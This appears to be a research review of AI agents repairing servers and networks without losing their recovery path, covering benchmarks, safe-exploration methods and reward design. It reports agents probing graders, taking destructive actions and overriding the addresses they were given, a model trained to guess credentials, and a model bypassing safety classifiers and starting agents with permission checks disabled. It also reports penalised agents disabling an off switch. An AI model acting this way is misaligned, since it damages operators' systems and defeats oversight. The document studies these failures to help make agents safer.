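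### Repairs that work but aren't finished

Gao and colleagues ran each of 18 combinations of model and agent software three times on each of the 12 *InfraBench* tasks. The models came from nine companies, not including OpenAI. The tasks included restoring power to a machine, repairing a storage cluster and removing a crashed database server. Every attempt started on a fresh system, usually with a 30-minute limit, and nobody helped the agent.

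Average scores, which include credit for partial repairs, ranged from 45.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenCode to 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code. Even the best combination left something wrong or undone in 8 of its 36 attempts.

Gao and colleagues also sorted the individual checks by what they test.

| Type of check | What it tests | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Whether the system works again | 1,276 of 1,395 (91.5%) |
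| Durability | Whether the repair survives a restart | 131 of 162 (80.9%) |
| Cleanup | Whether the agent removed what the incident or installation left behind | 189 of 486 (38.9%) |

All the cleanup checks come from just two tasks, so the overall pass rate of 38.9% is weak evidence of how well agents clean up in general. In one task, the agents had to clear a marker showing that an incident was still open, and they passed 1 of 54 checks. In the other, they had to remove installation leftovers and outdated scheduler limits, and they passed 188 of 432.

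Durability is more relevant to keeping a way back. On a network task, an agent could correct the running settings without saving them, and the fault would return at the next restart. An agent may leave a change unsaved while testing it, so that a restart will undo it, but has to save the change before finishing.

### Opening a database before copying its log

One *InfraBench* failure comes close to cutting a recovery path. SQLite can write recent changes to a separate log file and copy them into the main database later. In this task, the agent needed that log to repair the database. It could lose the log in four steps:

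1. The agent opens the database to see what is wrong.
2. SQLite processes the log automatically, and may skip any parts that it can't read.
3. SQLite clears or deletes the log, for example when the agent closes the connection.
4. The agent finds that records are missing, but it no longer has the file it needs to recover them.

In 13 of the 18 combinations, the agent destroyed evidence this way in at least one attempt. Copying both files first and opening the copy would have prevented this. Five combinations averaged a perfect score on the task and four averaged zero. Some of the successes are doubtful, because Gao and colleagues flagged 19 commands on this task in which agents searched for the grading files or otherwise probed the grader.

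The damaging command, which opens the database, looks like a harmless read, so an agent that asks for approval only before it writes would run it without asking.

### No fresh attempt after breaking the network

Gao and colleagues rerun an attempt if the test system fails before the agent starts work. Once the agent has started, the attempt counts, even if the agent breaks a route, disables a network interface or makes another machine unreachable. The grading program then marks whichever checks fail. If the damage stops the grading program from running, the attempt scores zero. Without this rule, an agent could get a fresh attempt by wrecking the machine whenever a repair was going badly.

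The average score can't show how often agents cut off the whole system, because an agent that does so gets the same zero as one that repairs nothing.

Other evidence suggests that agents handle network changes well. On a task to repair a faulty network-card configuration in a database cluster, where a mistake could cut a connection, 16 of the 18 combinations averaged a perfect score and the other two averaged 0.92 out of 1. All 18 averaged a perfect score on restoring power through an out-of-band controller, so even the weakest agents could use a second channel when that was the task.

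Gao and colleagues also had a language model review recorded commands for seven kinds of danger, including network disruption. It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, none for network disruption. But they had logs for only 515 of the 648 scheduled attempts, including just one of the 36 by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They kept only the positive findings, so the lack of a flag doesn't show that the model reviewed a command and found it safe.

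This audit missed at least some disruption. In a task based on a real incident at a university computing centre, agents had to restore trust between servers after one was rebuilt with a new identity. Some agents restored it but left another server unreachable.

### Repairing a service without knowing what was wrong

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 problems in live applications running on Kubernetes, with faults ranging from a wrong port number to a failing disk. An agent first submitted a diagnosis and then tried to repair the system. Each combination of agent and model attempted every problem three times. Half of the tests included unrelated disturbances, such as a program that briefly crashed and recovered.

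| Agent and model | Repaired, no disturbances | Repaired, with disturbances | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis, no disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 54.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 34.6% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 21.7% |

The last column shows that agents often fix a system they have misunderstood. They may recognise a symptom and apply a familiar remedy, or keep changing things until the symptom stops. STRATUS with Sonnet averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.88 after a correct one. On a live system, each extra attempt is another chance to make the earlier state impossible to restore.

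This gap is wider on harder problems. Claude Code repaired 71.6% of the 34 problems taken from two older benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, and 74.4% of the 13 with new kinds of failure. But it correctly diagnosed 74.5% of the older problems and only 38.5% of the new ones.

Clark and colleagues credit STRATUS's high repair rate with Sonnet to its ability to undo a failed repair and try again. The comparison with Claude Code only weakly supports this, because Claude Code, using the same model without STRATUS's undo system, came within three points and did much better once there were disturbances. The STRATUS team's own test is better evidence because it removed only undo from the system.

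*SREGym* scores a repair by whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy, so an agent that fixed the application and then removed its own permissions would presumably pass.

AIOpsLab and ITBench don't fill this gap. AIOpsLab separately scores how well an agent detects, locates, explains and repairs each failure. ITBench also covers security compliance and the cost of cloud services. Clark and colleagues point out that in both benchmarks an agent can find and switch off the program that injects the fault, which has no equivalent in a real outage.

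### Breaking one part of a network while changing another

Zhou and colleagues tested five agents on planning data-centre capacity, repairing routes and correcting network rules in Kubernetes. On average, 24% of the agents' answers were correct. The agents used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

One agent assigned the wrong IP addresses and broke connections that had been working. Another deleted a running program and interrupted its service. On the Kubernetes tasks, agents using GPT-4o were often too quick to make unsafe changes, while others did nothing even when a safe repair existed. *NetArena*'s step-by-step safety check doesn't separately score whether an agent keeps its own access, so losing it counts against the agent only if it violates one of the task's listed constraints.

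More recent models do much better on a different set of tasks. Liu and colleagues collected 3,840 runs on 480 *NetConfArena* tasks, in which agents configured several emulated routers using the manufacturer's own commands. They tested two Qwen3 and two DeepSeek V4 models, each with and without extended reasoning, and allowed 20 turns per task. Pass rates ranged from 4.6% for Qwen3-8B to 85.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, both without extended reasoning.

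Some agents replaced details they had been given. In one run, the agent ignored the link addresses in the task and made up its own. The new configuration was consistent, but not what the operator had asked for. On a live network, an operator who relied on the old addresses could be unable to log in.

In one successful run, the agent added a routing rule and the device accepted it without an error, but the new rule replaced an earlier one on the same interface. The agent discovered this only because it checked the resulting routes. It then reread the configuration, removed the new rule and restored the old one. Excluding configuration reads and answer submissions, the DeepSeek models spent between 52% and 59% of their actions on checks like this.

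The final score can miss such damage. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a configuration could pass every test and still break connections outside the task. The score also doesn't measure whether the agent keeps its own access.

### Destroying progress over several turns

In *NetAgentBench*, Twabi, Ding and Kondo (2026) studied how agents lose progress. They gave four models five tasks that involved setting up or repairing routing, and limited each run to 100 turns and 30 minutes. GPT-5 completed 24.0% of its 75 runs, Qwen3-Coder-30b 12.0%, Llama 3.3 6.7% and Qwen3-Coder-Next 5.3%. The paper reports 25 repetitions per task, but 75 runs over five tasks would be 15 per task.

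The agents had particular trouble with OSPF, a routing protocol in which later settings depend on earlier ones. A router needs addresses before an operator can assign it to an area, and it needs both before it can exchange routes with its neighbours. An early mistake made later checks fail, and agents responded with more destructive commands until time ran out. All four models got about a quarter of the required properties working before that share began to fall. Twabi and colleagues call the destruction of a partly correct configuration "coherence collapse".

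They also looked for five warning signs, such as repeating the same command or issuing at least three destructive commands within any five. GPT-5 showed at least one of these signs in 38.7% of its runs, the highest rate of the four, mainly because of bursts of destructive commands. Llama 3.3 had the lowest rate, 21.3%, but this is weak evidence that it is safer, because it stopped after an average of 3.6 turns and rarely finished its work.

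*NetAgentBench* also applies an agent's configuration commands a second time after a successful run and tests whether the network still works. Twabi and colleagues give the example of an OSPF setup that first stops every interface from exchanging messages with its neighbours, then lets one interface resume. This is harmless on a new router, but on a working router it briefly interrupts the messages and may drop the connection to a neighbour. An agent that resends its commands after a timeout could cause this interruption.

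The agents couldn't lock themselves out by breaking the routing, because their commands reached the routers through Docker rather than over the network they were configuring. On a remote network with only in-band control, the first destructive command might have cut off their access.

### What better tools change

Agents do less damage when they can look things up and work in steps. Asadli and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B on two ways of repairing their 231 faulty network configurations. In one, the model received the whole problem and answered once. In the other, it could choose which files to read and edit them in up to 30 steps, but couldn't use the Batfish simulator until it submitted its answer.

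When the models gave a single answer, repairs by one of the open models newly broke as many as 34.2% of the requirements. With the tools, that share fell below 6% for the open models. Two models were also tested with the simulator, which reduced the damage further.

More steps didn't always help. Qwen3.5-9B broke more requirements with a larger step budget, perhaps because it lost track of its earlier work. The agents edited only a working copy of the files, so no mistake could lock them out, and the study doesn't measure lost access.

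The commands available to an agent also matter. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) kept the model and the task the same and changed only how the agent could act on an emulated network. The options ranged from a raw command shell to a structured request describing the service the agent wanted. When the agent made a structured request, software applied the change across all the devices as one transaction, tested it and reversed it if it failed.

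In the main task, the agent had to add two sites to a customer's 25-site network, move two others and remove one. In a simpler task, it had to set up a new service while the network was losing packets and some machines were cut off.

| Result | Raw shell | Structured request |
|---|---|---|
| Main task completed | 0 of 6 runs | 6 of 6 runs |
| Steps used on the main task | 40, the limit | 3 |
| Text processed on the main task | About 375,000 tokens | About 42,000 tokens |
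| Simpler task completed despite faults | 0 of 4 runs | 4 of 4 runs |

In all six shell runs, the agent set up about 85% of the required connections and never finished. Somebody then has to complete the change or reverse it, so the operator needs a way back.

This was a small trial with one unnamed model, and the structured request had several advantages. The agent didn't have to inspect a faulty network to choose its next command, and the researchers had already programmed the steps for applying and testing a change. Bracciale and colleagues can't tell which of these advantages explains the result.

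No run damaged another customer's service, whichever interface the agent used. Bracciale and colleagues attribute this to the network, which keeps customers' traffic separate, and to the agents' tendency to give up rather than force a change through. They list lockout among the outcomes they measure but give no figures for it. One of their intermediate interfaces prevents the agent from changing the management connection, which seems sensible for any job that doesn't require that change.

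### Mistakes that start early

Wang, Wen and colleagues traced 95 failed runs back to their first mistake. In the 88 runs with numbered steps, the median first mistake came 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between that mistake and the visible failure was 67% of the run. A checkpoint taken halfway through would therefore often already contain the mistake.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the agents had a chance to notice their mistake because evidence contradicted the mistaken belief or action before the run failed. In 41 of these, no agent mentioned the evidence, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged. Even when an agent or a tool flagged a problem, the response never fully removed the error. Typically, the agent chose a different next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

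On the example server, an agent might wrongly conclude early on that address B works. A refused login at B would contradict this, but the agent could blame the refusal on a slow network and remove A's rule anyway.

These figures need some caution because a language model labelled the runs, and nobody has yet measured how often people would agree with its labels. People had separately marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and the model's answer was within one step of theirs in 59% of those. Only three of the 95 runs included an action that touched a shared system, so the study can't show how often agents damage live systems or lose access to them.

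### What a test of the way back would record

None of these eight studies gives a score in its main text for whether agents kept their own access or had a working rollback. Gao and colleagues plan to check rollback in a future set of cloud tasks.

A test that checks only the final state can miss whether an agent kept a way back. Suppose one agent adds address B to the example server and stops. Another adds B, removes A's firewall rule and locks itself out. Neither has finished the job, and customers notice nothing in either case. A test that looks only at progress and customer traffic could give both agents the same score, although only the first can still continue or go back.

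A better test would try a new login after every command, using the same credentials and route as the agent. It would record the first command after which login failed, and whether the agent got back in without help. The test system would need its own out-of-band connection to inspect and reset the server after a lockout.

To test the rollback, the test system could stop some runs at random points, since a rollback that works at the end of a job may fail in the middle. It would then carry out the agent's recovery procedure and record whether the server returned to an acceptable state, how long that took and whether any data was missing. The test would also have to score whether the agent completed the job in uninterrupted runs, because an agent could avoid locking itself out by doing nothing.

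Some servers should contain a hidden fault, such as an SSH service that listens only on address A, to catch agents that never test address B. Without such faults, an agent could pass by memorising the right order of steps.

The test would need many runs, because even a rare lockout can be serious. Bracciale and colleagues use the rule of thumb that if something never happens in *n* independent runs, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. An agent with no lockouts in 36 attempts, the number each combination had on *InfraBench*, could still have a lockout rate of about 8%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a lockout. At 30 minutes each, those runs would take 150 hours of machine time, which a laboratory could spread over many servers.

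## Can agents be trained to keep the way back open?

A laboratory that can detect when an agent locks itself out of a test server can use the same server for training. In reinforcement learning, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the choices that led to higher rewards more likely. The agent will learn to protect its recovery path only if doing so raises its reward.

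### What a score for the final state misses

Many tasks reward only the result. Yu and colleagues, for example, score a run by comparing its final state with the correct one. Suppose two agents change the address where administrators log in to a server from A to B. One removes A as soon as it has entered B's settings, and B happens to work. Before removing A, the other saves the old settings, logs in at B and checks that it can restore A. Both leave the server in the same state, so the second agent gets no extra reward for preparing a rollback it didn't need.

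A risky order of steps earns a different reward from a safe one only when it fails. If the risky order works 95% of the time, the chance that eight attempts all succeed is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. In a training method that compares eight such attempts, the rewards would therefore be identical about two times out of three.

Failures in training also do little lasting harm, because the agent usually starts its next attempt on a fresh system. Even *InfraBench*, which counts such failures, takes off no extra points for a lockout.

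### The penalty at which the safe order wins

Suppose the risky order takes 10 steps and succeeds 95% of the time, while the safe order takes 13 steps and succeeds 99% of the time. Every failure is a lockout, and a failed attempt uses as many steps as a successful one. The agent earns *R* points for success, pays *c* points for each step and loses a further *L* points for a lockout. Its average rewards are:

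Risky order: 0.95*R* − 10*c* − 0.05*L*

Safe order: 0.99*R* − 13*c* − 0.01*L*

The safe order scores higher when *L* is greater than 75*c* − *R*. If success earns 100 points and each step deducts 2, the penalty has to exceed 50 points.

| Lockout penalty | Risky order | Safe order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 73 |
| 50 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| 100 | 70 | 72 |

Without a penalty for lockouts, the risky order scores higher only because each step loses points. If each step lost less than about 1.33 points, the safe order would score higher even without that penalty. Developers have reasons to deduct points for steps, since long runs cost money and keep customers waiting, but the deduction also teaches agents to skip tests. A real lockout can easily do damage worth more than half the value of the job, so a penalty above 50 would be realistic here.

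### Refusing steps with no way back

Researchers worked on this problem with robots and games before language-model agents existed. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, considered a robot that has to explore unfamiliar terrain and might get a call to return at any moment. They accept a plan only if the robot could then get home with at least a chosen probability, δ:

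P(the robot gets home after a recall) ≥ δ

An agent must know which action leads back, not only that one exists. Suppose it knows that one of two passwords opens a server's console, but not which one, and that the console locks permanently after one wrong guess. A way back exists, but the agent has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

Deciding whether any plan meets the condition is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. Every plan that meets it is safe, but it also rules out some safe plans.

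The researchers tested the method on a simulated rover crossing two square kilometres of Mars, using real height measurements. The rover could descend steep slopes but couldn't climb them. They measured how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of getting home | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
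| 70% | 35,975 |

Without a requirement to be able to get home, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. Even with the strictest version of that requirement, it learned more than twice as much. The best result came from a setting that allowed up to a 30% chance of never getting home, a risk few operators would accept for a live server.

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained an agent to judge for itself whether it could return. One learned policy, or rule for choosing actions, tries to do the task. Another tries to bring everything back to the starting state, and learns to estimate how well it would do so after each possible action. Before the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the program checks that

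*Q*reset(*s*, *a*) > *Q*min

where *Q*reset is the estimate and *Q*min is a threshold. If the estimate is too low, the program blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. In the simplest case, where a successful reset earns 1 point and a failed one earns 0, *Q*reset is the estimated probability of getting back.

In one small grid, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the steps needed to solve the task. A simulated robot arm learned to push a puck as well as a conventionally trained one, but with half as many manual resets. A simulated running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as with conventional training and earned a higher reward.

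The reset policy has to learn from mistakes. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. A server agent would need to make those mistakes on disposable machines. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, though reconnecting a test server is much easier than recovering a company's only database.

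### Charging for lost options

Some jobs need an irreversible step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. Instead of forbidding such steps, they subtract a penalty from the reward:

reward for the task − β × *d*(*s*; *s*′)

The penalty *d* compares the current state *s* with a baseline state *s*′, and β sets how much the penalty counts. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to other states:

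*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum covers all *N* possible states *x*. In the simplest version, for a system without random events, *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it can't.

While either address works, the agent can reach 15 of the example server's 16 states. If it removes A's rule before B works, it can reach only the state it is in. It has lost access to 14 states, so *d* is 14/16, or 0.875. If it removes the same rule after B works, it can still reach all 15 and *d* is 0. The penalty therefore discourages the command only when it would cause a lockout.

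If an agent's baseline for comparison is the starting state, it has a reason to prevent other people's changes. In one simulated test, such an agent took a dish off a restaurant's conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. On a live system, it might block a colleague's planned deletion.

If the agent instead compares the present with what would have happened if it had never acted, it may undo its own good work. In another test, an agent earned its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by asking what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. They also look ahead from that point to catch damage that appears later.

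A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, reaches its maximum after any irreversible step, so the agent is penalized no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. The relative reachability penalty increases with the number of options lost. In a test with a movable box, it led the agent to choose the less damaging route.

More worryingly, some penalties on lost options led agents to disable an off switch that could have ended their run. This happened when the penalty covered only losses and compared the agent's options with those it would have had if it had never acted. Agents penalised for any change in their options, whether a loss or a gain, left the switch alone. A penalty for lost access might similarly teach a server agent to stop its owner from revoking its login. Training should therefore penalise only lockouts that the agent causes,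 and reward the agent for accepting an authorised loss of access.

The exact calculation is practical only for tiny simulated worlds, because it compares every pair of states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a few representative states and giving more weight to those that people value. For a server, the representative states could include "an administrator can log in" and "the latest backup is restorable".

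### Learning which steps are one-way

A program can also estimate reversibility from the order of events. If recordings often show a door both opening and closing, the change is probably reversible, whereas a vase that is always intact first and broken later probably can't be restored. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, trained a neural network to predict which of two moments from a run came first. *Learning to Undo* (2025) uses the same measure, in which a score near 1 indicates a one-way change and one near 0.5 indicates no fixed order.

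Grinsztajn and colleagues proved a link between order and reversibility. Suppose an action takes the agent from one state to another. If the original state comes after the new one in only 10% of the pairs, the agent has at most a 20% chance of returning to it, as long as its behavior doesn't change.

That condition matters because an agent's habits can make a reversible action look irreversible. If the agent always adds address B and never removes it, the network may learn to classify adding B as irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by training the network on data from agents that vary their behaviour.

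They used the estimates in two ways. One method subtracts points for steps that look irreversible. An agent trained this way learned to solve all 1,000 levels in a test set of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which pushing a box into the wrong place can make a level impossible. The other method rejects such steps and has the agent choose again. With this method, an agent learned to cross a simulated lawn without ever stepping on the grass, even during training, but it learned more slowly.

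All four groups tested their methods only in simulation, and none of their agents was a language model.

### Does caution make agents timid?

An agent can avoid every lockout by doing nothing or asking a person to approve every command. In Eysenbach and colleagues' test on a small grid, some agents stopped exploring and never solved the task when the threshold was too high. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover learned less than a quarter as much at the 98% setting as at the 70% setting. Grinsztajn and colleagues also warn that a strict threshold can prevent an agent from learning a new task.

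But moderate caution often reduced reward only slightly. On the robot-arm task, a higher threshold cut manual resets by 33% with almost no loss of reward. Without any caution, the rover got stuck.

What an agent learns depends largely on whether the reward makes it cautious about a particular command or about the situation in which it uses that command. If every firewall deletion were penalized, the agent would learn to leave A's rule in place forever, even after B works. A penalty based on relative reachability would let it remove the rule at that point without being penalized.

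Asking for approval needs a penalty too, or the agent will learn to ask every time and interrupt people even more often than Waghmare and Sufi's scheme would. In the earlier example, with a penalty of 50 points, a lockout leaves the agent 150 points worse off because it also fails to earn 100. If B has a 5% chance of being broken, a test that always detects the fault is worth 7.5 points. A login test takes one step, which loses the agent 2 points. If a request for approval loses it 5 points, the agent does better to test B itself, and it also learns more from the test than a person could by reading the command.

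*When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes PAINT, a program that learns to recognise irreversible states and asks for help if the agent seems to be in one. On a server, however, the agent has to ask before it gets locked out, because afterwards it may have no way to send the request.

### What Anthropic reports about Claude

In its June 2026 system card on the pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model behaved about as well as an earlier one, Opus 4.8, but "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions".

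Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) covers one model released with two levels of safeguards. Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier Claude models. It was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass human approval, but less willing than Mythos 5. It also accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5, which is risky if someone falsely tells an agent that the owner approved a deletion.

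Training can also teach agents the wrong way to recover access. Anthropic found that some of its computer-use training environments had accidentally rewarded a model for guessing credentials. The model carried the habit into environments it hadn't trained on. Anthropic then checked all its computer-use environments and removed the faulty ones from future training runs.

This matters for any environment that rewards an agent for getting back in after a lockout. If the score depends only on whether the agent regains access, guessing an administrator's password earns as much as using a recovery route set up in advance. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had also used a credential it hadn't been given for the job. But good habits might also spread between environments if bad ones can.

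Anthropic's automated tests of the model's behaviour include few very long runs or runs with several agents, where an agent is most likely to lose track of a timer or a colleague's change. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the next version, which helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Larger migrations give an agent more chances to remove its own means of recovery.

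### An environment that rewards a working rollback

To teach agents to keep a way back, developers need an environment where the agents can lose it, but in *NetAgentBench* nothing an agent does can stop its later commands from getting through. A server that the agent controls only in-band, over the same network connection its changes could break, would be enough.

The training program can make rollback valuable to the agent by sometimes recalling it, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's method, and rewarding it only if it restores the server's earlier state.

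In the earlier example, the risky order earns 75 points and the safe order 73 when there is no lockout penalty. Suppose the program interrupts some runs and awards 100 points for a successful rollback. The safe order always allows a rollback, the risky order allows it half the time, and both use the same number of steps in interrupted runs. The safe order then earns 50 points more on average in an interrupted run and 2 points less in any other. It has the higher average score overall if the program interrupts more than one run in 26.

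The grading program has to carry out the rollback or monitor the agent doing it. If it rewards the agent just for producing a backup file or a rollback script, the agent may learn to produce files that nobody can use to restore the system.

Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 method called SRC that uses rollback to construct training data. Their own method works while the agent runs and leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't teach the model to keep a way back when the rollback tool is missing.

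### A trained habit and an enforced limit

Training changes how likely an agent is to choose a dangerous step, while an enforced limit blocks the step if the agent chooses it. The methods described here include both kinds.

| Method | Habit or limit | What happens when a step looks irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Habit | The agent loses points in training |
| Grinsztajn and colleagues' penalty | Habit | The agent loses points in training |
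| Grinsztajn and colleagues' filter | Limit | The agent has to choose again |
| *Leave no Trace* | Limit | The reset policy takes over |
| Reversibility Classes | Limit | The program asks a person |

A trained habit can carry over to a tool that nobody has classified, and it doesn't disappear when a summary of the conversation drops an instruction. But small error rates add up over long jobs. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of locking itself out at each step, it has about a 1% chance of doing so in 10 steps and a 63% chance in 1,000.

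Anthropic has tested adding safeguards to a trained model, though against malicious instructions in web pages rather than lockouts. Without the added safeguards, attackers succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1. None succeeded with "auto mode", which scans what the agent reads for malicious instructions and uses a separate classifier to approve its actions. For the older Fable 5, auto mode reduced the attack success rate from 6.04% to 0.09%. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the approval classifier.

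A limit must also be one that the agent can't bypass. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. In very rare cases, it started other agents with permission checks turned off. In these cases, which made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, the model was trying to finish the user's task. An agent trying to complete a migration has the same motive to bypass a check that protects its way back. The server or cloud provider should therefore enforce the limit, using permissions that the agent can't change.

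Limits based on learned estimates can also be wrong. When Eysenbach and colleagues used a single network to estimate whether the agent could return, instead of combining several, the agent failed to learn the pushing task and still needed many manual resets. Fixed rules are more predictable, but the people who write them can still misjudge a step. Waghmare and Sufi's program gave the expected class in all 738 of their rule checks, but they had derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks show that the program follows its rules but don't show whether the rules are right.

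An operator also can't assume that a limit will catch the lockouts that training doesn't prevent, because the same hidden fault can defeat both. If training prevented 90% of lockouts and a limit stopped 90% of the rest, only 1% would get through, but the limit may stop fewer if it misses the same faults as the agent. For example, if an SSH service listens only on A, the agent may wrongly believe that B works, and a limit that checks only B's address and firewall rule will let it remove A. A limit that requires a successful new login at B would prevent this.
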